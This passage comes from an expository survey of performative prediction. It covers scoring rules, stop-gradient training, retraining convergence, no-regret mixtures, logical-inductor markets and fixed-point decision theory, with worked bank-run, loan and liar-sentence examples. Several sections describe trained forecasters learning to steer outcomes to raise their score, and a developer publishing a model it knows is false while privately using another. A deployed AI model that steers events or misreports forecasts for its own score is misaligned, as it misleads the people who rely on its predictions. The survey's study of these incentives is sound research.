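For such cases, they propose rewarding the forecaster mainly for how well things turn out for the decision-maker, with a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make steering the decision worthwhile. This works only if someone can say in advance what counts as a good outcome.

### The training signal decides what the forecaster learns

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), the makers of a forecasting machine want it only to be accurate, but it ends up interfering with the world in ways they didn't intend. One worry in the story is that stocks will rise because the machine predicts they will. Whether a real machine would learn to choose predictions for their effects depends on how its makers use the scoring rule in training.

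Machine learning has a wider literature on models whose use changes the data they face, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys. For a single forecast, the mathematics is short. As the forecast rises, the average quadratic score changes at the rate

4(f(p) − p) + 2f′(p)(2p − 1).

The part 4(f(p) − p) is the benefit of moving towards the event's current probability. The part 2f′(p)(2p − 1) is the benefit of shifting the event towards whichever side the forecast favours. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, show that ordinary training uses only the first part. The model makes a forecast, observes an outcome, and adjusts the forecast to fit that outcome better, treating the outcome as given. Programmers call the omission of the second part a stop-gradient, after the software command that blocks a quantity from influencing an update. Under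 such training, a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 can settle only at a fixed point, where f(p) = p.

Other training methods restore the missing part. Policy gradient methods, from reinforcement learning, sample varied outputs and reinforce those that score higher, whatever the reason. Q-learning estimates the score of every possible forecast from random trials, then picks the forecast with the highest estimate. In the bank-run case, the three methods lead to quite different announcements.

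| Training signal | Forecast starts at 0.1 | Forecast starts at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Small adjustments to fit each outcome | stays near 0.1 | falls to 0.1 |
| Small adjustments that raise the whole average score | falls to 0.03 | rises to 1 |
| Trying all forecasts and keeping the best | jumps to 1 | jumps to 1 |

So the same scoring rule and the same starting point of 0.55 can lead to either a 10% or a 94.6% chance of a run. The incentive to influence outcomes can also return by accident. Treutlein and Hudson warn that if engineers train many models with a stop-gradient and keep the settings with the highest total score, their search favours whatever influences the outcomes successfully.

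A model trained only on historical data can't learn that influencing outcomes can improve its score, because its forecasts can't change the past. Treutlein and Hudson describe such a model, once in use, as two parts that respond to each other. One part matches the forecast to the model's beliefs, and the other updates the beliefs in response to the forecast. Both parts meet their objectives only at a fixed point. If the forecasting part instead chooses first and anticipates the update, the result is again the performatively optimal report. They also caution that in new situations a model may pursue a goal other than the one training rewarded, and that searching for a fixed point could itself have bad effects.

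A forecaster can make people more predictable without anyone intending it. If someone asks a machine each morning what they will do that day, and tends to follow the answer, the machine learns the habits it has helped to create, predicts them more confidently, and so strengthens them.

The same distinction appears in no-regret learning, where a forecaster tries to keep its average score close to that of the best rival. Oesterheld and colleagues score the rival on the outcomes produced by the forecaster's own announcements. If the scoring rule is strictly proper, the response continuous and the scores suitably bounded, the average regret tends to zero exactly when the average error does. The forecasts needn't converge and may keep moving between fixed points. If one instead scores the rival on the outcomes its own announcements would have caused, a newspaper that always forecasts 0.1 has a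 regret of 0.072 a day for not announcing a run with probability 1.

The closest experimental evidence with trained forecasters comes from *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), which proposes rewarding two or more forecasters according to who is more accurate, so that one's gain is another's loss. A forecaster then gains nothing by making the event easier to predict, because that helps its competitors equally. In a toy environment that rewarded influencing the outcome, models trained on this objective did not learn to do so. The objective also removed the behavior from a model that already had it, faster and more fully than taking away the reward for influence did. The paper proves that, in its setting, only zero-sum competition can ensure honest conditional forecasts. The toy experiments can't show whether the training results would hold for large models.

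### When traders' prices move the event

Competition between two forecasters is a bet in disguise. Subtract one quadratic score from the other, and the difference is

4(p₁ − p₂)(y − m),

where m is the average of the two forecasts. The higher forecaster has in effect bought 4(p₁ − p₂) tickets from the lower one at the price m. Suppose the newspaper prints the average. If both say 0.9, one of them can gain by switching to 0.1, which moves the printed forecast to 0.5 and the chance of a run to 0.476, so tickets sold at 50 cents are worth 47.6. If both say 0.1, neither can gain by switching. Competition of this kind therefore picks the low forecast in the bank-run case, though only because 0.6 lies closer to 0.9 than to 0.1.

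Oesterheld and colleagues extend the idea to a market of many traders. Each trader submits a forecast and receives a score from a proper scoring rule. The market price is the average forecast, weighted by each trader's share of the capital, and it determines the event's probability. In equilibrium, a trader's error is at most the earlier bound multiplied by that trader's share. The result assumes that every trader knows the response map and that an equilibrium without random choices exists. Oesterheld and colleagues don't prove that such an equilibrium exists.

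Under the earlier map f(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p, a single forecaster with full control of the price announces 0.9. If one trader holds half the capital and many tiny ones hold the rest, the big trader reports 0.838, the tiny ones report 0.804, and the price is 0.821. The event's probability is then 0.804, so the small traders are right and the market price is too high. With 100 equal traders the price is 0.801, within a tenth of a percentage point of the event's probability. In the market with one big trader, people could follow the small traders' reports instead of the price, but if everyone did so, the published price would no longer be what moves the event.

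Besides shading a forecast, a large trader can profit by causing the event they bet on. Suppose tickets on the bank run trade at 10 cents and depositors watch the closing price. The price is fair, so a small trader leaves it alone. A rich trader can keep buying until it reaches 90 cents. If the price rises steadily with each purchase, the tickets cost 50 cents on average and are now worth 90, because the high price has made the run likely. Demski's story also raises this problem, which it calls markets for entropy, where people profit by causing what the market didn't expect. The score-maximising newspaper chose the bank run because it was predictable, while this trader chooses it because nobody else expected it.

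Betting pushes prices towards accuracy when traders treat the event's probability as given. The definition of a logical inductor includes this condition, because it evaluates a trading strategy's earnings using the prices actually posted and the truths that followed. A trader gets no credit for outcomes that different prices would have caused. Like a stop-gradient, this removes the reward for steering the event but does not determine which fixed point is chosen.

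The betting test and the scoring test give opposite rankings of two forecasters on daily liar sentences at level 0.8. The first forecaster, limited to whole percentages, gets its highest quadratic score, 0.91, by saying 0.79 every day, which makes every sentence true. The second says 0.799 on 80% of days and 0.801 on the rest, and averages only 0.68. But a trader can buy a ticket from the first forecaster every day at 79 cents and collect a dollar, making unlimited profit over time without having to detect a sharp threshold. The second forecaster withstands every trader whose orders change smoothly with the price.

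## Retraining a model on outcomes it has influenced

A lender's credit model uses one set of parameters to estimate the default risk of thousands of applicants. These estimates affect the outcomes they predict, because the lender charges applicants who look risky more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Companies usually respond to such shifts by retraining the model on recent data and releasing the new version, which then changes the data again.

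*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which first appeared in 2020 and started the field of that name, examines when this cycle settles on a model and whether that model is a good one.

### Stable models and optimal models

The main tool is the distribution map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from releasing a model with parameters θ. A response map is the special case in which the model is a single forecast p and the data are a yes-or-no outcome that is yes with probability f(p). The general map also covers changes in people's features, as when applicants close credit lines to look safer.

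A loss function measures a model's error, so lower is better. For a yes-or-no event, the squared error (y − p)² ranks forecasts in the same order as the quadratic score.

- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that the stable model produces.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss when every model is judged on the data it would itself produce.

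Squared error is lowest when a forecast matches the event's frequency, so retraining replaces a forecast p with f(p), the frequency that results from forecasting p. A forecast is stable if it is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. A model that covers many people can be stable without being accurate about individuals. If half of a lender's applicants repay 60% of the time and half repay 40% of the time, and its model must give everyone the same forecast, then 50% can be stable although it is wrong for both groups.

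Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) retells the example with loans. Each applicant has a feature x, which is +1 if favourable and −1 if not. The model forecasts that the applicant will repay with probability ½ + θx. The true probability is ½ + mx + eθx, where m is the coin's bias and e is the strength of the forecast's effect on repayment.

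If m = 0.1, e = 0.2 and the lender starts by giving everyone the same forecast (θ = 0), 60% of the favourable group and 40% of the other group repay. Fitting the model to these data gives θ = 0.1. Releasing that model moves the rates to 62% and 38%, so the next fit gives 0.12, and the two after that give 0.124 and 0.1248. The stable value solves θ = m + eθ, so it is m/(1 − e), or 0.125.

To find the optimal value, we let the data change with θ. The average squared error is then ¼ − 2mθ + (1 − 2e)θ², which is lowest at θ = m/(1 − 2e), or 0.167.

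| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Forecast for the favourable group | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Share of that group who repay | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| Average squared error | 0.2344 | 0.2333 |

The optimal model overstates the difference between the groups because this makes repayment a little more predictable, as also happens with single forecasts scored after the world has reacted. The distortion is small here but grows quickly with e. At e = 0.39, the stable model correctly forecasts 66% repayment for the favourable group, while the optimal model forecasts 95% but only 78% repay.

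### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three conditions.

- The loss is strongly convex with constant γ. As the parameters move away from the best fit, the slope of the loss grows at a rate of at least γ, so every dataset has one clear best fit.
- The loss is smooth with constant β. A small change in the data or the parameters changes the slope of the loss by at most β times as much.
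- The distribution map has sensitivity ε. Changing the parameters by a distance t changes the data by at most εt. They measure the change in the data by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. For a yes-or-no event, it is just the difference between the two probabilities.

If ε < γ/β, exactly one model is stable, and retraining converges to it from any starting model. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

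The proof compares two models, θ and φ, and the models that retraining would produce from each. φ's refit minimizes the loss on φ's data. Switching to θ's data changes the slope at that refit by at most βε times the distance between θ and φ. Because the loss on θ's data is strongly convex, this bound on the slope means that θ's refit is within βε/γ times that distance of φ's refit. So if βε/γ is below 1, every round of retraining brings the two models closer together.

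For squared error on a single forecast, γ and β are both 2, so the absolute slope of the response map must stay below 1 everywhere. The coin example meets this condition with ε = 0.2, and each round of retraining shrinks the gap to a fifth of its previous size.

The bank run in case C does not meet this condition, because the slope of its response map reaches 1.245 near a forecast of 0.53. Retraining still converges, but to either 0.1 or 0.9 depending on the starting forecast, as in the earlier runs from 0.55 and 0.65.

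| Round of retraining | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |
| Limit | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Retraining can also fail to converge. On the liar sentence at level 0.5, which Perdomo and colleagues use as an example, the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

Without strong convexity, even a tiny influence on outcomes can prevent convergence. Suppose the parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is yθ, and the outcome y is 0.001 times the released θ. If y is positive, the best fit is −1, which makes the next y negative, so the next best fit is +1. A linear loss always has its minimum at one end of the range, so a tiny change in the data can move θ from one end to the other.

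Engineers can make a loss more strongly convex by adding a penalty that pulls the parameters towards a default value. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that this may eliminate desirable stable points. In case C, adding 0.3(p − 0.5)² to the squared error makes retraining converge from any start. But it also replaces all three accurate forecasts with a single stable forecast of about 0.32, which is inaccurate because a run then occurs 27% of the time.

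Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. For the coin, with forecasts limited to the range from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.2 and the actual distance is 0.042. For the bank run, the bound is 1.245, which is uninformative because two forecasts between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. A forecast of 0.1 is stable there, while the forecast with the lowest error is 1.

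### Finding a stable model can be intractable

If people's responses are continuous, the parameters are bounded and the loss is convex, a stable model exists even when the influence is strong. Retraining may fail to find it, and other methods may too. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding a nearly stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which has no known fast method. In a single-number problem like the bank run, repeatedly halving the interval still works, so the difficulty comes from having many parameters.

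The reduction starts from any continuous function T that maps a set of parameters to itself. It assumes that releasing the model x produces data with average (1 − λ)x + λT(x), where λ is small. With squared error, the best fit is that average, so the stable models are exactly the fixed points of T. Because λ is small, the data mostly follow x and the sensitivity is barely above 1. A fast and precise enough method for finding stable models just past the threshold would therefore find the fixed points of any such function. The problem remains hard even if the data's average is a linear function of the parameters plus a constant.

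### Mixtures of models

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, February 2026) avoids both obstacles by letting the developer pick a model at random from a mixture each time. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the pooled data the mixture produces.

The method applies no-regret learning to whole models instead of single forecasts. Regret here is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model on the same data. The average regret per round must tend to zero even when an opponent chooses each loss after seeing the model.

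Suppose a no-regret algorithm releases models θ₁, …, θ_T, and each release produces one new data point. Farina and Perdomo prove that the equal mixture of these T models is stable up to an error of regret/T, for any distribution map. The no-regret property bounds how much better any fixed model could have done on the same data points. Each data point is a random draw from the distribution its model produced, but the sampling errors average out, so on average the bound also holds for the distributions. The proof doesn't require comparing one model's data with another's, so the map can be discontinuous.

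Ordinary retraining can fail this requirement because it fits each model only to data from the latest release. Fitting to all the data so far has no regret if the loss is strongly convex. In the earlier traffic example, where drivers avoid a road they expect to be crowded, expectations alternated between 80% and 40% forever. A model that averages all past results predicts 80%, then 40%, and then 60% every time after that.

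#### The liar sentence

The liar sentence at level 0.8 has no fixed point, so no single forecast is stable for it. Refitting to the outcome a forecast produces always lowers the squared error on that outcome by more than 0.04. But a mixture of two forecasts, one on each side of 0.8, is nearly stable.

| Forecast | How often the sentence is true | Squared error | Error of the best single forecast on the same data |
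|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 always | 100% | 0.044 | 0 |
| 0.8 always | 0% | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.799 with probability 0.8, 0.801 with probability 0.2 | 80% | 0.1606 | 0.16 |

Moving the two forecasts closer to the threshold brings the mixture's error as close to 0.16 as one likes. If a mixture puts a fraction w of its weight below 0.8, its error exceeds that of the best single forecast by at least (w − 0.8)², so every nearly stable mixture makes the sentence true about 80% of the time. Liar sentences at this level also come true about 80% of the time when a logical inductor prices them. Its prices approach 0.8, so a trader who bought every day would profit if more of the sentences came true, and one who sold every day would profit if fewer did.

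Fitting to all past outcomes reaches these proportions without using the threshold. If the first forecast is 0, the sentence is true, so the next forecast is 1 and the sentence is false. The next four forecasts are 0.5, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.8, and the sentence is true for the first three and false for the last. From then on, the sentence is repeatedly true for four days and then false for one, and by day 1,000 the forecasts stay between 0.799 and 0.8.

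Farina and Perdomo work through the same procedure for a threshold of ½, where the forecasts also settle just below the threshold. The stable mixture is also performatively optimal in this case, because its error in the limit is 0.25, the lowest possible. With a threshold of 0.8, the stable mixture is not performatively optimal, because announcing 0.79 every day has a much smaller error.

#### What the guarantee needs

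People must respond to the model the developer drew from the mixture, not to the mixture itself. Farina and Perdomo give the example of Wisconsin public schools that offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff graduate noticeably more often than those just above it, so the response jumps at the cutoff. Each student reacts to help that depends on their own prediction, whichever model produced it. The mixture is stable in the sense that no single model would have predicted better across all students. Someone who knew which model had made each prediction might still predict much better, as with the liar sentence.

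The loss must also suit a no-regret algorithm, which usually means it must be convex in the parameters. Squared error on a linear model is convex, but the losses of neural networks generally aren't. A follow-up paper by the same two authors gives a nonconvex loss, 1 − (z − θ)², for which every mixture misses stability by at least ¼. So the theorem can't show that retraining a large neural network stabilises it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports that its results on retraining language models are in line with the stability theorems, which is encouraging but weaker than a proof.

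*Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that in the standard setting, the world also reacts to each model as if it were the first one released. Depositors who have lived through ten false alarms would not react that way. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on all earlier models, and to several developers whose models jointly shape the data.

### Fewer releases

The no-regret method may need a very large number of releases. The follow-up paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, September 2026), gives the example of a social media platform that might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Its new method finds a mixture within ε of stability after about d log(1/ε) releases, where ε is now the permitted error and d is the number of parameters.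 Earlier methods needed a number of releases that grows as a power of 1/ε.

The method has two phases.

1. It releases a model near the middle of the range still under consideration and collects a batch of data. The data show in which direction the loss falls, and the method discards the part of the range that lies the other way. It repeats this until the remaining range is tiny.
2. Without releasing anything else, it calculates weights for the models already released so that no rival does much better on the weighted data.

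For the liar sentence at level 0.8, the first phase repeatedly halves the interval containing the threshold. The first two forecasts, 0.5 and 0.75, come out true, and the next two, 0.875 and 0.8125, come out false. After ten releases, the closest forecasts on either side of the threshold are 0.7998 and 0.8008. Mixing them with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 comes within about 0.0003 of stability. The general guarantee for fitting to all past data requires about 37,000 releases for the same accuracy, although the method would probably need far fewer in a problem this simple.

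The method requires a convex loss but no assumption about how people respond. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can use substantially fewer releases in the worst case once ε is below 1/d. The method reduces the number of releases but not the total amount of data, which still grows as d/ε², or d/ε for strongly convex losses.

They also show when randomising is unnecessary. If εβ/γ is at most 1, with ε again the sensitivity, the average of the models in the mixture is itself a nearly stable model. This result requires a slightly stronger form of stability, which their method provides. The condition fails for the liar sentence, where the average forecast in the table's mixture is 0.7994, which makes the sentence true every time.

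They also prove that exact stability may be impossible even for mixtures. The liar sentence is an example because any forecast strictly below 0.8 can be improved slightly, and a mixture without such forecasts never makes the sentence true.

### Why the data never count against a stable model

A developer can check whether a model is stable by collecting data while it is in use, fitting a new model to that data and seeing whether the new one does better on it. Checking whether the model is optimal requires knowing what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, therefore compare stable points to echo chambers, where "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs".

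In case C, a newspaper that forecasts a 90% chance of a run has an average squared error of 0.09. A forecast of 10% would have an error of 0.73 on the same outcomes, but if the newspaper had published 10%, its error would also have been 0.09. Collecting more data while publishing 90% would make the newspaper more confident that 10% is wrong.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "learning" for fitting the current data better and "steering" for changing the world so that it is easier to predict. If the newspaper changes its forecast from 0.9 to 1, its error on the current data rises from 0.09 to 0.1, but steering then lowers the error to 0.054. Retraining, like training with a stop-gradient, takes only the error on current data into account, so the forecast stays at 0.9.

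A developer who can steer outcomes may also gain from publishing one model and using another. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that this allows a lower error than publishing and using the same model. In the loan example, the lender could publish forecasts of 100% for the favourable group and 0% for the other, which would move the repayment rates to 70% and 30%. If it privately based its decisions on the actual rates, its error would be 0.21, compared with 0.233 for the best single model it could both publish and use. Applicants would then be responding to forecasts the lender knows are false.

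An accurate forecast can even have the largest error. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a predictor can pass every bounded test of its accuracy on the data it produces while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. For example, suppose the response map is f(p) = 2p − 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1. A forecast of 0.5 is exactly right, but its expected squared error is 0.25, the same as for guessing a fair coin. Every other forecast has a smaller error on the data it produces, and forecasts of 0 and 1 have none. Outcomes recorded only under a forecast of 0.5 would not reveal that other forecasts have smaller errors.

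### No regret and no exploiting trader

The betting test resembles the no-regret standard closely enough that one partly implies the other. Suppose a rival always forecasts c, and a trader buys 2(c − p) tickets whenever the price is p, selling if the number is negative. The trader's profit on an event with outcome y is

2(c − p)(y − p) = [(y − p)² − (y − c)²] + (c − p)².

The bracket is the amount by which the rival beats the forecaster in squared error, and the last term is never negative. So if a fixed rival's total lead grows at a steady rate, this trader makes unlimited profit. The trader's order also varies continuously with the price, so a logical inductor must not be exploitable by it.

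Perdomo's tests are also bets. Each test multiplies the forecast's error, y − p, by a number that may depend on the forecast and on the person's features. The average is the profit per round of a bettor who buys that many tickets. Suppose forecasts influence outcomes but not features. Perdomo proves that an algorithm that can keep every test in a collection near zero against any opponent then yields a randomised predictor that passes those tests, even if outcomes respond discontinuously to forecasts. The collection can't include every test, because the exact bettor on the liar sentence beats any predictor.

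Both standards judge rivals on the data that actually occurred, so a newspaper that always says 0.9 in case C passes both.

No-regret learning compares the forecaster only with fixed models, while the betting test allows any strategy that a fast program can carry out. On the liar sentence at level 0.8, the procedure that fits to all past outcomes has no regret, but after the first few days every fifth sentence is false. A trader who knows when the false sentences occur can sell one ticket on days 6, 11, 16 and so on, and buy one on each remaining day. This earns about 80 cents on each false sentence and 20 cents on each true one, or 32 cents a day on average, and the strategy needs no sharp threshold. Adding a feature for the day's place in the cycle would let the model learn this pattern, but it would also change the forecasts, which might create a new pattern.

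No-regret learning also allows more loss than non-exploitability does. Total regret may grow without limit as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. For general convex losses, the usual guarantee for gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each outcome, allows total regret to grow like √T. A trader who won √T dollars while risking a bounded amount would count as exploiting the forecaster. In return for this weaker guarantee, no-regret learning covers whole models whose release changes people's features as well as their outcomes, and it can take little compute. However, it needs an outcome after every round, whereas a logical inductor must price sentences that may take years to settle or may never settle.

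A logical inductor couldn't keep up the five-day cycle on the liar sentence at level 0.8, because the trader who knows the cycle would exploit it. About 80% of its prices must still fall below the threshold, but in an order that no polynomial-time trader can predict well enough to profit from.

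## Choosing among several forecasts that would each come true

The truth-teller sentence at level 0.5 is true exactly when its price is above 0.5, so 0 and 1 are both accurate prices for it. A logical inductor that prices a new sentence of this kind every day could settle near either value, and no permitted trader could exploit it.

### The market for truth-teller sentences

If the price is 0.99, the sentence is true, so buyers gain a cent per ticket and sellers lose a cent. A trader who knows that a price of 0 would have been just as accurate can't profit from this, because tickets pay out according to what happened at 0.99. At a price of 0.01, the sentence is false, and sellers gain the cent instead.

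Traders do rule out most other prices. Suppose a trader starts buying when the price passes 0.51 and increases its order smoothly to one full ticket at 0.55 and above. Every ticket it buys pays $1. The inductor may take a long time to prove whether a sentence is true, so the trader limits how many unsettled tickets it holds. If the price fell between 0.55 and 0.95 on infinitely many days, this trader would gain at least 5 cents infinitely often, and so exploit the inductor. The same argument works for any range strictly between 0.5 and 1, and a trader that sells rules out the ranges between 0 and 0.5. In the long run, every price must therefore be close to 0, 0.5 or 1.

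Jessica Taylor, who worked on both reflective oracles and logical induction, pointed out that the criterion doesn't determine which of the accurate values a logical inductor gives, so different inductors will give different prices. The published algorithm generates its traders from a list of Turing machines (idealised computer programs), and its prices depend on how much weight it gives each machine.

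A market with two traders shows how the weights matter. The buyer orders 3 tickets at any price up to 0.9, with the order shrinking to zero as the price rises from there to 1. The seller offers 2 tickets at any price from 0.1 upwards, with the offer shrinking to zero as the price falls from there to 0. Their orders cancel at 0.933, so the market maker, the part of the algorithm that sets each day's prices, posts that price. The sentence is true, and the seller loses 13 cents to the buyer. If each trader's orders grow with its wealth, the price will rise towards 1 over the following days. If the seller had initially offered 3 tickets and the buyer had ordered 2, the first price would have been 0.067, the sentence would have been false, and the price would have fallen towards 0. In both cases the trader who starts with more money is right, although neither trader knows anything about the sentence.

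### Whether the price could stay at one half

A price of 0.5 is the worst possible forecast for the truth-teller sentence, since it is always off by about 0.5. It is also a repelling point, because the sentence is true when the price is just above 0.5 and false when it is just below. Traders can make it very hard for prices to stay there. The following argument is a sketch, not a proof.

A steep trader orders K(p − 0.5) tickets at price p, up to a limit of one ticket either way. It buys above 0.5 and sells below, and every order is profitable. If the price is 0.501 and K is 100, the trader buys a tenth of a ticket and gains about 5 cents. K can also grow from day to day. A program can write down 2ⁿ in about n steps, so a polynomial-time trader can use K = 2ⁿ on day n, or even K = 2^(n²). The gap between the price and 0.5 would have to shrink faster than any such trader could magnify it.

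If the price were exactly 0.5 every day, every sentence would be false, and a trader who sold one ticket a day would gain 50 cents on each. So the price would have to be slightly above 0.5 on about half the days, in an order that no efficient trader could predict. Prices for liar sentences must meet the same kind of requirement.

An inductor designed for the purpose could probably meet both conditions. Suppose the steep trader starts with more money than all the others combined, and the market maker always posts the balancing price closest to 0.5. If the other traders want to sell on balance, the price rises just far enough above 0.5 for the steep trader to take their tickets. The sentence is then true and the sellers lose. If the others want to buy, the price falls slightly below 0.5 and the buyers lose. The other traders gradually lose the money they would need to move the price. If this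 is right, the trader test permits a forecast that is wrong by half every day, even though two exact forecasts are available. Nothing in the published algorithm favours 0.5, and a rich enough trader who buys at every price up to 0.9 would push the price away from it permanently.

### Picking the fixed point with the best consequences

If neither evidence nor betting can decide between accurate forecasts, a forecaster could choose the one whose consequences it prefers. Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT) makes this a general rule for rational agents. Scott Garrabrant and several colleagues developed it, and Abram Demski has explained it and its difficulties.

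A FixDT agent starts with a function b, rather than with probabilities as an ordinary Bayesian agent does. Given any probabilities the agent might adopt, b returns the probabilities it would expect events to have as a result. In effect, b is the agent's estimate of the response map. The agent then follows two rules.

1. The epistemic constraint requires it to adopt probabilities p that are a fixed point of its own function, so that b(p) = p.
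2. The instrumental constraint requires it to choose, from those fixed points, the one with the highest expected utility.

In the bank-run case, a newspaper that knew the response map and preferred that banks stay solvent would print a forecast of 0.1. Similarly, someone who knows that a pill is a placebo, and that placebos work for people who expect them to, may as well expect to get better.

Demski requires the response map b to be continuous so that a fixed point always exists. An agent can therefore only approximate a liar sentence's map, by expecting a very steep drop near the threshold instead of a jump. Demski regards this as a limit on how precisely an agent can know itself.

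An agent can combine several hypotheses by taking a weighted average of their functions, which lets it use hypotheses that specify very little. Suppose one hypothesis is only that the first of two banks has a 20% chance of failing, and another is only that the two banks will fail or survive together. Each hypothesis's function adjusts any proposed probabilities as little as possible to make them fit that hypothesis. At the fixed point Demski has in mind, the banks fail together with probability 0.2, whatever the weights. He describes this as the only kind of fixed point, but there are two others. With equal weights, the agent could also be certain that the second bank will survive and give the first a 10% chance of failing, or be certain that the second will fail and give the first a 60% chance. Both of these fixed points are unstable, because the slightest doubt about the second bank would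 grow until the agent reached Demski's fixed point.

An agent that cares only about consequences might wonder why it should choose only among fixed points. If the newspaper printed 2%, the chance of a run would be about 8.1%, a little below the 10% that follows an accurate forecast. One answer is that the newspaper wouldn't believe its own 2% forecast, because it would expect a run with probability 8.1%. If depositors could see that belief and reacted to it, the chance would be 9.3%. If the newspaper then came to believe 9.3% and depositors reacted to that, the chance would be 9.7%, and so on up to 10%. This answer works for an agent whose beliefs are visible to others. But a newspaper whose readers see only the printed number could still lie, and here an accurate forecast would make a run almost two percentage points more likely than printing 2% would.

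The two rules can also select an equilibrium in a game. Suppose two friends want to meet, but one prefers the park and the other the cinema. If the first friend chooses the best fixed point and the second responds to what the first will do, they meet in the park. If both choose their favourite fixed point, the theory doesn't yet determine what happens, because each would need to know how the other would react to a change of belief.

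FixDT could also do without a separate list of actions. A robot's designers might connect its motor so that it runs whenever the robot assigns more than 75% probability to the motor running. "The motor will run" and "the motor will not run" are then both self-fulfilling, and the robot starts the motor by expecting it to start. Actions become the parts of the world that respond to the agent's probabilities. But the robot has to find out which parts those are, and Demski thinks this is a problem for the theory.

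### A false hypothesis that nothing refutes

Suppose a newspaper in the bank-run case considers two hypotheses. The first is the true response map, with its fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The second is that the chance of a run is always halfway between the printed forecast and 0.9. The newspaper's own estimate of how the chance of a run depends on the forecast is the weighted average of the two.

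If the false hypothesis has 20% of the weight, the newspaper expects that printing 10% would make a run 18% likely, so it can't honestly print 10%. Once the false hypothesis has more than about 16% of the weight, the newspaper's only fixed point is 90%. It prints 90%, and runs happen nine times in ten. Both hypotheses predicted that rate, so the evidence never shifts weight from the false one to the true one.

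Changing the forecast would expose the mistake. If the newspaper printed 10% on ten occasions and one run followed, the odds would shift by a factor of about 40 in favour of the true hypothesis. The epistemic constraint rules out this experiment, because the newspaper doesn't believe that a forecast of 10% would come true. Demski compares this to a known weakness in using prediction markets to make decisions. A rich trader can bet so heavily that an option will turn out badly that nobody chooses it, and the market then returns the trader's money because the prediction is never tested. A newspaper that retrains on outcomes gathered while forecasting 90% would also stay at 90%, but FixDT was supposed to do better, because its instrumental rule explicitly searches for the best forecast.

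### Why attracting points are easier to learn

Demski argues that an agent may still be able to learn the attracting fixed points, because a trader who is nearly right about them makes a profit. If the newspaper prints 91%, a run happens 90.6% of the time. A trader who thinks the correct forecast is 90% sells tickets at 91 cents that are worth 90.6 on average. The profit gives that trader more influence, which moves the forecast closer to 90%.

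Near a repelling point, a trader who acts on the same kind of knowledge loses money. If the newspaper prints 61%, a run happens 61.2% of the time. A trader who correctly believes that 60% is a fixed point, and sells to bring the forecast down to it, loses about 0.2 cents a ticket. If the price is exactly 60 cents, all bets are fair, so a trader who holds it there earns nothing on average. That trader is still exposed to bad luck, and Demski expects them to go broke eventually.

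He presents all this as grounds for pessimism but doesn't claim to have proved that learning is impossible. Several replies followed.

Vanessa Kosoy thinks that an agent restricted to attracting points can learn what it controls. In Kosoy's sketch, an agent controls one of two switches and a fair coin sets the other, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Its function is an equal mixture of the two hypotheses. If the first switch keeps ending up where the agent expected and the second looks random, the evidence favours the hypothesis that it controls the first. Its fixed points then allow it to choose that switch's position. If the connection between belief and switch made those positions repel, the agent would have a single fixed point and nothing to choose. Kosoy therefore sees little wrong with settling for attracting points. Demski worries that an attracting point may be terrible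 when a repelling one is wonderful.

Another reply is that an agent can locate a repelling point by testing forecasts on either side of it, even if it can't drift towards it. If a newspaper prints 55%, a run happens 53.8% of the time, and if it prints 65%, a run happens 66.0% of the time. The run is less likely than forecast at 55% and more likely at 65%, so a continuous response map must have a fixed point in between. The mathematics is sound, but the method would be slow, because the newspaper would need more than 7,000 outcomes at each forecast to distinguish gaps of about one percentage point from chance. It would also have to publish forecasts it expected to be slightly wrong, which breaks the epistemic constraint.

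A third exchange concerned whether the agent would learn anything after reaching a new fixed point. The objector noted that any hypothesis that denies the fixed point makes a wrong prediction there and should lose weight. Demski replied that the trader who identified the fixed point cannot reliably profit from it. The objector seems to be measuring how a rival's money typically grows, and Demski the average profit from betting against that rival. Suppose the price and the true probability are both 0.6, and a rival who believes 0.8 makes a bet that multiplies its money by 1.33 if the event happens and by 0.5 if it doesn't. On average the rival's money stays the same, since 0.6 × 1.33 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1. But it typically shrinks by about 10% a round, so after many rounds the rival will almost certainly have lost nearly everything. Rivals who persist in the error therefore lose their influence,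 even though the average profit from opposing them is zero.

One objector didn't think the difficulty mattered much. If doing a handstand under the full moon with a burning banknote between one's toes would create utopia, the objector argued, nobody would ever find out, and this is hardly a defect in a theory of learning. Demski agreed that the cases are similar and said the difficulty counts against FixDT only in the sense that the theory would be better without it.

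### When the good forecast repels

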